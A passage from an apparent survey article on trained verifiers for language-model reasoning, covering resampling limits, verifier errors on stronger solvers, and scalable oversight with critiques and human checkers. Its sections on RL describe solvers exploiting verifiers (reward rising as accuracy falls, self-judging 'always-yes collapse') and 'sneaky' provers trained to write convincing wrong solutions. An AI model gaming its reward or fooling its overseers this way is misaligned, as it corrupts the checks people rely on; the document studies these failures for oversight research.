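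Fine-tuning on a fixed set of critiques, as Khalifa and colleagues did, has a similar weakness when the verifier later guides a search. Lightman and colleagues came closer to interactive training when they had people label wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly. A developer can collect such examples for either SFT or RL, so the result isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. The result also matters less for a verifier that judges finished solutions from a generator that never receives its verdicts.

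### Assumptions that real training breaks

| Assumption | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| One candidate is always right | A model may be unable to represent a perfect verifier |
| The expert never errs | Graders miss flaws and disagree about standards |
| The expert can judge every proposed step | The ten-step example could require 350 judgements per problem |
| The generator has a fair chance of finding a good next step | On hard problems it may have almost none |
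| The learner can keep track of all remaining candidates | Fine-tuning adjusts a single set of weights |
| New problems come from the same source as the training problems | Users bring problems of other kinds |

If the assumption about the generator fails, it does little harm, because the system can answer "I don't know". Wrong labels are more serious, since a single one can make the learner discard the perfect candidate. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels, sets without a perfect candidate and efficient computation as open problems.

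They do offer a way to avoid consulting an expert during training. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has all of them, a program can judge a step by looking it up. This might work for some puzzles, but a proof usually has too many correct versions to list.

### Why more attempts do not make an accepted answer more reliable

In practice, developers often apply a verifier to whole answers and keep sampling until it accepts one. Suppose the generator is right with probability p. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

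- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability a = p × TPR.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability b = (1 − p) × (1 − TNR).
- The verifier rejects the answer, with probability r = 1 − a − b.

The system returns a right answer if the first attempt is right and accepted, or if the verifier rejects the first and the second is right and accepted, and so on. The total probability is

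a + ra + r²a + … = a / (1 − r) = a / (a + b),

which is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

This is the base-rate formula from the first section, and it doesn't include the number of attempts. If the system gives up after a fixed number of attempts, it returns fewer answers, but the same proportion of them are right. More attempts therefore make the system more likely to return an answer, but don't make the answers it returns more likely to be right.

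*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives realistic numbers for this formula. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, writes short programs, and the verifier is a set of unit tests that run each program on sample inputs. In the paper's model of this system, the tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
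|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 87% | 13% |
| An attempt is right and accepted | 87% | 13% |
| An attempt is wrong and accepted | 3.3% | 21.8% |
| The accepted answer is right | 96.4% | 37.4% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.1 | 2.9 |

On the hard problem, the verifier nearly triples the chance of a right answer, but most accepted answers are still wrong. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the tests would have to reject 99.2% of wrong programs.

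A user who doesn't know whether a problem is easy or hard has another reason to stop early. In Stroebl and colleagues' model, 58% of problems are easy. The chance that a problem is easy falls to 17% after one rejection and 3% after two. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free.

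Stroebl and colleagues tested these ideas by collecting many programs from models of different strengths. They used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much more extensive tests to check which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

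Weaker models' programs were more likely to be wrong yet pass the original tests. As a result, some weak models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The exact numbers depend on the tests, and tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. But the limit applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

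### Raising the limit with a stricter threshold

The limit is fixed only if the verifier's two rates are fixed. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, studied verifiers that give scores, where a user can demand a higher score and accept fewer answers. This lowers the TPR, but it can lower the rate of false acceptance even more. What matters is the ratio

R = TPR / (1 − TNR),

because the odds that an accepted answer is right are R times the odds for a single answer. In the hard example, R is 4. If a stricter threshold raised it to 100, 94% of accepted answers would be right.

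Dorner and colleagues prove that the limit depends on R among the very highest-scoring answers. Best-of-N selection approaches the same limit as N grows. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. A stricter threshold may help generative verifiers less, because their scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

Results with a few attempts don't reveal this limit. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B chose equally well among a few answers to grade-school problems, but a gap appeared as the number of answers grew. They also prove that accuracy can fall as the number of answers grows only if a stricter threshold sometimes makes accepted answers less reliable. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline beyond 400 solutions, which suggests that their verifier had this fault on some problems.

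Searches that check every step are especially sensitive to false acceptance. If the generator that gets one step in five right is paired with a verifier that accepts 95% of good steps and 5% of bad ones, the formula above implies that an accepted step is good 83% of the time. All ten steps are then good only 15% of the time, compared with one time in ten million without the verifier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the problem that small errors by a step verifier can grow into serious failures during a search. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that guided search beat plain repeated sampling when samples were few but eventually did worse as their number grew.

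### What a model can gain from its own verdicts

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy that a model gains when a verifier filters its answers. If J(f) is the accuracy of generator f, and f[g] is the same generator after verifier g has filtered its answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

For a single problem and a verifier that accepts or rejects, this gap is the limit on repeated sampling minus p. In the example above, it is 9.4 points on the easy problem and 24.4 on the hard one. It is positive for any verifier that does better than random guessing. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the largest possible gain. It is 72% on the easy problem and 28% on the hard one.

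A model can also filter its own answers and then train on the ones it accepted. Song and colleagues show that

accuracy after training − accuracy before ≥ gap − copying error,

where the copying error measures how far the trained model falls short of the filtered answers. If training does no more than copy those answers, the model gains no more than the gap. RL doesn't necessarily avoid this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that RL with a fixed verifier's accept-or-reject verdict as the reward leads to the same filtered answers, as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero.

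If the verifier's rates stayed the same, repeating the process would keep improving the model. With R equal to 4, accuracy on the hard problem would rise from 13% to 37%, then to 71% and 91%. But when Song and colleagues repeated the process with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

As an extreme case, suppose the model always rejects the same three quarters of its wrong answers and always accepts the rest. After one round, it gives only answers it accepts, so further filtering changes nothing and accuracy stays at 37%. Song and colleagues suggest that the real models similarly settled on wrong answers to some questions. The models also became less likely to give at least one right answer in many attempts.

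The gap was close to zero from the start for trivia questions. Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which they presumably rate as more plausible than other wrong answers. This may explain why the result differs from Davidson and colleagues' finding that models check facts better than they recall them.

### Why averaging does not remove systematic errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a certain solution in a share q of its readings. Over K independent readings, the observed share will typically differ from q by about

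√(q(1 − q) / K).

This random error shrinks as K grows. But q doesn't change, so when a wrong solution has q above one half, the majority vote becomes more likely to accept it as readings are added. The table compares a wrong solution that the verifier usually rejects with one like the AIME solution that passed 38 of 50 checks.

| Verdict based on | Accepts the wrong solution if q = 30% | Accepts the wrong solution if q = 76% |
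|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 76% |
| Majority of 11 readings | 8% | 97% |
| Majority of 51 readings | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Requiring every reading to accept, as Kong and colleagues did, would usually catch the second solution, but not a flaw that every reading misses.

A different kind of check can remove some systematic errors because it may fail on different solutions. Song and colleagues found that the scores from their checking methods were only weakly correlated. For Qwen2-1.5B, filtering by the probability of the word "Correct" gained 5.3 points, filtering by a written evaluation with a mark gained 2.8, and keeping only answers that passed both gained 7.7. But combining checks didn't help the smallest model, whose written evaluations were almost useless.

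### What theory leaves to experiment

These results establish when a verifier can be learned in principle. The candidates must include a correct one, the labels must be reliable, and there must be enough examples to rule out the others. The results don't establish whether fine-tuning a particular language model will produce such a verifier.

The elimination argument gives a bound on mistakes that is too high to be useful for a real model. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power of 128 billion verifiers, so the majority strategy could make up to 128 billion mistakes. Yet Khalifa and colleagues improved much larger models with 1,000 critiques. Pretraining had probably given those models much of the ability already, so fine-tuning didn't have to search through all the possible verifiers. Experiments on problems that a fine-tuned model hasn't trained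 on are needed to find out how close it comes to the right verifier and whether its remaining errors are random or systematic.

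## Whether verifiers hold up on new fields, stronger models and heavy use

A verifier's error rates are measured on one set of solutions, but its users will also give it solutions by newer models and problems from other fields. Some will use it as the reward for training a solver, which then adapts to whatever the verifier accepts. Most controlled experiments on these changes used models that were prompted to verify solutions but not trained to do so. These experiments show what makes a solution hard to check, but only experiments with trained verifiers show whether the benefits of instruction tuning persist under these changes.

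### Better solvers make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the problem, the solver and the verifier independently to separate the causes of verification errors. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all prompted. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each then judged samples of every model's solutions without seeing the correct answers.

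Wrong solutions by strong models were much harder to catch than those by weaker ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger model wasn't simply failing on harder problems. The verifiers usually accepted correct solutions, and the solver's strength affected those verdicts much less.

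This makes a large difference to someone relying on the verdicts. If both solvers are right half the time and the verifier accepts every correct solution, 76% of the solutions it accepts from the weaker solver are right, compared with 55% from the stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in solutions from stronger solvers. In the examples the team examined by hand, strong models tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the drop. If the key is wrong, a strong solver is more likely than a weak one to be marked wrong for a correct answer, which a verifier should accept.

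Filtering therefore helped weaker solvers most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. For the strongest solvers, replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier made little difference, because neither verifier could filter out many errors.

### Harder problems cause false rejections

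On harder problems, the verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues explain that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so when it gets the problem wrong, it rejects correct solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own working, which leaves most of them unexplained.

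A verifier that judges solutions by comparing their answers with its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0%. If the solver's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the verifier accepts the half that match its own answer, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 50%. The two rates average 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On the hardest verbal reasoning problems, some verifiers averaged below 50%.

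Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models had the same trouble with strong solvers' errors, but unlike the others, they also caught fewer errors as problems got harder, so their TPR and TNR both fell. The base-rate table in the first section therefore looks optimistic for difficult problems, because it kept the TPR and TNR fixed as the share of valid solutions fell.

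### Checking a relative's work

Models also have trouble verifying solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues, who likewise studied prompted models, found that filtering improved accuracy most when the solver and verifier came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself.

They then measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were, using a program that converts the meaning of a text into a list of numbers. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Verifiers may be biased towards familiar reasoning, but the models' strength could also explain part of this result. Two strong models often write similar solutions, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder to catch.

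Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by an average of 35.4 points and made them better at filtering other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether training a model to verify removes this weakness. The question matters because developers often build the verifier and the solver from one family, as *ScalePRM* did when it used a Qwen verifier to train a Qwen solver.

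### Trained judges and newer solvers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested trained verifiers on solutions by stronger models. Their judges compare two solutions by the same solver, one right and one wrong, and get credit only if they pick the right one in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The judges trained on about 70,000 comparisons of weak solvers' solutions to olympiad-style problems. These solvers were right 17% to 26% of the time, while the strong solvers in the test were right 42% to 50% of the time.

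GPT-4o wrote several judgements of each training pair. SFT used only those with the right verdict. Singh and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two outputs more likely relative to the worse. Here, judgements with the right verdict counted as better than those with the wrong one. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

| Judge | Solver | Untrained | SFT | SFT and DPO |
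|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 30.8% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 27.8% | 41.9% | 55.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 33.8% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 29.1% | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 40.8% | 47.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 38.0% | 46.6% | 65.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit of training judges carried over to stronger solvers. Compared with the same model before training, SFT raised accuracy by 7 to 15 points on weak solvers' solutions and by 9 to 14 on strong solvers' solutions. With DPO added, the gains were 23 to 31 points for weak solvers and 24 to 28 for strong ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that trained judges struggle with stronger solvers, since every judge was less accurate on their solutions, but the untrained models were also less accurate on them, by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

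This is encouraging for the 2025 claim, but comparing solutions can miss one kind of failure. A judge that became more lenient towards everything a strong solver wrote could still pick the better of two solutions, but it would do badly when it had to accept or reject a single one, which is the setting where Zhou and colleagues saw error detection fall sharply. The strong solvers were also only moderately strong, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

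The results are less encouraging for SFT alone. Adding DPO nearly doubled the gain for the two smaller judges and more than quadrupled it for Mistral-24B on weak solvers' solutions. Both methods used the same training pairs and teacher, so the wrong judgements that SFT discards seem to contain a lot of useful information. But DPO alone wasn't always better than SFT. It brought Llama-3.1-8B to only 39.4% on weak solvers' solutions, compared with 46.1% for SFT.

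Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new solutions to questions from the training set. Judges trained with both methods were about 5 points more accurate on these than on new questions when the solvers were weak, and 6 to 10 points more accurate when the judges were trained and tested on strong solvers. For untrained models, the difference was less than 2 points. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the proof verifier trained by Kong and colleagues could have gained if its test proofs addressed problems from its training set.

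### From mathematics to other fields

Training on mathematics gives a verifier practice in following an argument and recalculating its steps, some of which should help in other fields. ThinkPRM, trained only on mathematical critiques, beat a scoring verifier on physics and programming problems, but FARE-20B helped much less with programming than with mathematics.

Neither comparison shows how much of the benefit of training carries over to a new field, which would require the same model's scores before and after training in both the old field and the new one. Tyen and colleagues came closer by testing a fine-tuned model on held-out tasks, where it remained weak.

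In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared trained and prompted verifiers across four sciences. They collected about 4,000 university-level or competition questions, had QwQ-32B answer them, and had specialists label the answers. The verifiers saw the reference answers, so their main task was to recognise a correct answer in another form. In one physics question, the reference gives a particle's path as y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the model's answer is x = (3/2)y + 10, which describes the same line. The table shows how often the verifiers were right when they read the whole response and had room to reason.

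| Verifier | Trained to verify? | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | Yes | 81.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 89.2% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 76.2% | 88.8% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 85.4% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 81.1% | 95.4% | 85.3% | 62.3% |

Both trained verifiers were least accurate in mathematics, the most common field for training verifiers. xVerify-8B-I's main problem was false rejection. It accepted only 55.8% of the correct answers in mathematics, compared with 96.5% in chemistry. Qwen3-14B accepted 80.1% in mathematics. So a verifier's accuracy in one field is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another. But Li and colleagues didn't control which fields the verifiers had trained on or compare the verifiers with the models they were trained from, so the results don't measure how well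 training in one field transfers to another.

The input format can also matter. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 94.0% of correct answers when it saw only the final answer, but 86.4% when it saw the whole response. A separate benchmark of the same name, *VerifyBench* (2025), also gave verifiers reference answers and found that models, especially smaller ones, still had considerable difficulty.

Verifying answers without a reference is likely to be harder in fields that depend on factual knowledge. Lu and colleagues found that prompted verifiers improved accuracy more in mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions about science, society or common sense. Training within such a field helps. When Singh and colleagues trained and tested Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, it gained 16 points from SFT and DPO together, compared with 31 on the olympiad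 problems. The smaller gain may reflect the smaller training set of 10,000 comparisons, but it is also consistent with models learning how to check answers from critiques more readily than they learn facts.

### How a solver learns to exploit its verifier

Using a verifier as the reward for RL is harder on it than any fixed test. Training makes higher-rewarded outputs more likely, whether they earn the reward by being right or by containing errors that the verifier misses. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model. With this penalty, the ideal result of training is

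new share of an output ∝ old share × exp(average reward / β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation.

Suppose half of a solver's outputs are right and earn an average reward of 0.9, because the verifier wrongly rejects one in ten. Another 49% contain ordinary errors and earn 0.2. The last 1% contain an unusual error that the verifier never notices, so they earn 1.0. The formula gives these results:

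| Optimisation | Right | Ordinary error | Unnoticed error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.77 |
| β = 0.1 | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.90 |
| β = 0.02 | 25% | almost 0% | 75% | 0.97 |

At first, the reward and the true accuracy rise together. Once the solver has no ordinary errors left to eliminate, its reward can rise further only if it more often makes the error that the verifier misses. The reward then keeps rising while accuracy falls sharply, so a developer who tracks only the reward would not notice the problem.

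The example assumes that the verifier gives graded scores or that its verdict on a given solution varies between readings. If the verifier always gave each solution the same yes or no, ideal training would only lead to the filtered answers, as in Dorner and colleagues' result. In real training, however, a solver can drift towards kinds of output that it almost never wrote before and on which nobody tested the verifier.

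Trained verifiers have failed both under optimisation and when the solver's output changed. Even choosing the best of many solutions, a mild form of optimisation, led the verifier trained by Cobbe and colleagues to make worse choices when the pool was very large. The *ScalePRM* solver learned to append unrelated problems, which was a new kind of output.

Even without such tricks, a verifier is likely to become less useful as training improves the solver. A better solver makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its mistakes will be the kind that Zhou and colleagues found hard to detect.

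### Fixed judges and judges that change

Models don't always learn to exploit a verifier over a limited amount of training. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) used prompted judges to train Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. This isn't a reasoning task, but a program can measure the true success rate. Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

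With gpt-oss-20B as a fixed judge, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 73.9% to 82.4% after 200 updates and 84.2% after 500. Training on the program's verdicts instead gave 87.2% and 88.9% at the same points. The gap between the two methods stayed just under 5 points, so there was little sign that the model was learning to exploit the judge. This may be because the checklist made the judge harder to exploit, or because 500 updates were too few for the model to learn how.

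When the model judged its own responses using the same weights that wrote them, however, its score fell to 55.1% by update 400. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge, and the update doesn't distinguish between the two. When they used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 updates. That judge was too weak to raise the score, but it didn't lower it either, because it couldn't become more lenient.

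Several changes prevented the collapse. Dash and colleagues kept training the model as a judge on examples with known labels and added a penalty for approving items in responses that had failed overall. This raised the score to 75.6% after 100 updates. They then added the model's latest responses to the judge's training data, labelling an item as satisfied if at least 75% of the model's verdicts approved it and as unsatisfied if at most 37.5% did. The score rose to 76.3%, and to 77.0% with eight verdicts per item instead of three. These last two gains are small for a test with 541 prompts. The total gain of about 3 points is much smaller than with gpt-oss-20B, although those runs were longer.

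### Retraining on new solutions

Retraining a verifier on the latest solutions addresses both problems, because it exposes the verifier to stronger solvers' errors and to any tricks they have learned. Singh and colleagues measured the first benefit by training judges on solutions from strong solvers instead of weak ones. This raised accuracy on strong solvers' solutions by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with SFT and DPO. On weak solvers' solutions, these judges were nearly as good as judges trained on such solutions, and sometimes better.

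Continuing to train an old judge was less effective than training a new one on strong solvers' solutions. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weak solvers' solutions and used DPO to train them for one further pass, on strong solvers' solutions. On strong solvers, these judges scored about 4 points lower than judges trained on strong solvers' solutions from the start. The new judges had made three passes through those solutions, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training.

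To develop DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues labelled each improved solver's proofs and trained the next verifier on them. But it is hard to find labels that don't repeat the verifier's errors. Dash and colleagues labelled new responses by the model's own verdicts, so any error shared by most verdicts could enter the training data as a correct label. An answer key avoids this for problems with a known final answer. If a new proof has no formal version that a computer can check, developers have to rely on experts, who will find errors harder to spot as the solver improves.

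## What trained verifiers offer to people who oversee AI systems

People who could not find the flaw in a long proof may still recognise it when someone points to it. The hope for scalable oversight is that a trained verifier could do the pointing:

1. An AI system produces an argument that is too long or too advanced for the person responsible to judge.
2. A verifier reads the argument and reports a suspected fault, with its location and a reason.
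3. The person checks only that point and confirms or dismisses the report.
4. The result decides whether to use the argument, or becomes a reward for training the system.

For example, a verifier could report that the proof about the circle never shows that a shortest curve exists. A reader who had missed this gap could then look for the argument and see that it isn't there.

This works only if the verifier reports real faults and misses few. In the first section's example of 1,000 proofs, half of them valid, the verifier trained by Kong and colleagues accepts 397 valid proofs and 75 invalid ones, so 84% of the accepted proofs are valid. A person then checks its reports on the other 528. If every rejection of an invalid proof names a real fault and the person makes no mistakes, they restore the 103 valid proofs among the 528, and the share rises to 87%.

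But if a quarter of the correct rejections cite invented faults, a person who rightly dismisses those reports and then accepts the proofs lets in 106 more invalid proofs, and the share falls to 73%. Careful human checking can therefore do worse than the verifier's verdicts alone if the verifier's reasons are bad. In both cases, the 75 invalid proofs that the verifier accepted stay accepted because they come with no report to check.

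Training such a verifier also takes labels, and for problems beyond human experts it is unclear who could supply them.

### Written critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried steps 2 and 3 with people in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They used SFT, which is instruction tuning in the narrow sense, to train a model to write critiques. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a text. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques by the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The table shows the results for summaries in which another labeller had planted a flaw that was meant to be hard to spot.

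| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labellers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The labellers found many more of the planted flaws with help, though they still missed over half. The share of their critiques that were valid barely changed, but they wrote more of them, so the number of invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The labellers could easily understand the texts, so the experiment shows that critiques help people notice flaws they would otherwise overlook, which is easier than helping them judge work they can't follow.

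Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could state the flaw. The models seemed to recognise some flaws they didn't state, and there was no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. A person can't check a flaw that the verifier detects but doesn't describe.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and the critic was trained with RL to write critiques that ranked highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

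CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

One bug that CriticGPT reported is easier to confirm than to find. A function was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", and it checked this by testing whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT flagged that a directory with a similar name would pass the test. The path "/safedir-old/passwords", for example, starts with "/safedir", so a programmer can confirm the bug in seconds.

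Longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more invented or trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

estimated quality + λ × number of comments,

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. Training gave the critic a better trade-off, with fewer false claims for the same thoroughness, but the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks remained quite high. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT, however. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out false reports. That is the part that step 3 gives them.

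McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, so about three in four reports revealed no serious problem. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and because a critique can sway its reader.

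### Training solvers to write checkable solutions

Another way to make step 3 easier is to change the solver. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school problems that a much smaller verifier could check. Each round had two phases:

1. The small verifier learned from labelled solutions to score correct ones above incorrect ones.
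2. The large model trained with RL in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.

The next round's verifier then trained on a mixture that included the new solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues gave human judges 45 seconds per solution. When the researchers trained the solver only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, and the judges' accuracy fell. Training the solver against the small verifier instead let people judge its helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved many more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the solver trained only for correct answers, a loss of performance called the "legibility tax".

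Human accuracy on the sneaky solutions declined over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this test may have had design flaws. If the result holds, errors that fool a small verifier tend to fool hurried people too, so the person in step 3 is not a fully independent check. The method also needs a known answer to every training problem, which rules out most problems where the need for oversight is greatest.

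### Recognising that a solution is flawed and naming the flaw

To be useful, a verifier's report has to name the right fault, and few tests measure that. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields, including questions about Lojban, an invented language. In most of the datasets, experts had located or described each error. Eight models judged the solutions, and another model checked whether the faults they named matched the experts' descriptions. The researchers did not train any of the models to verify. The table compares the best model on each test with human experts. Its F1 scores are ordinary F1, not balanced F1.

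| Material | Recognises flawed solutions (F1): best model | Expert | Names the flaw: best model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination questions | 93.7 | 54.8 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 97.0 | 89.0 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| The same, with the right verdict for wrong reasons | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 90.3 | 92.1 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
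| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 93.6 | 94.0 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

Models from 2025 matched or beat the experts on most of these tests, so the person checking a verifier's report will often be the weaker judge. However, some of the low human scores reflect disagreement among experts about how to describe an error, and the medical baseline comes from a single clinician.

The third row is the most relevant to oversight, because it resembles meta-verification. The task is to say what is wrong with an argument that gives wrong reasons for a correct verdict on a program. The best model succeeded 40% of the time and the human experts 26%. Low agreement among the experts suggests the task is partly ambiguous, but the result still casts doubt on whether people can easily check a verifier's reasons.

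A verifier can also score well on verdicts without writing useful reports. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but worse at naming the flaw. The best model on those questions named the first error in 69.1% of flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3, when also shown a correct solution, named it in 78.5%.

### Whether people judge more accurately with help

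The closest test comparing people's accuracy with and without a trained verifier involved checking facts, not reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and judge whether the sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

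The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people checking only about 15% of the sentences.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the model's output for the low-confidence sentences. Showing the search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other form of help clearly improved it. With only the evidence, raters did better when the model's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the model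 was right but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the gain and loss cancelled out.

Combining the model with evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because many of the assisted raters had taken part before. In a later round, when the raters had even more practice, combining the model with unassisted raters gave 90.3%. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output with the model's confidence reduced it.

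These results complicate step 2. A verifier that explains its objection persuasively may do harm when it is wrong. It is safer for the verifier to give people material to judge for themselves. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes other recent work that also found the main limits were how tasks are divided and how the help is designed, not people's raw accuracy.

Other studies found little or no benefit. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. The first study had 192 participants and used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model gave no overall advantage, though it helped when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4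 on how to do it. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not they had this guidance.

They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, some of that success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

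*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is still valuable when there is a lot to check, but misplaced confidence could offset the benefit.

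None of these studies gave people a verifier trained on long, expert-level reasoning, so the full procedure remains untested where it matters most.

### Code reviewers in daily use

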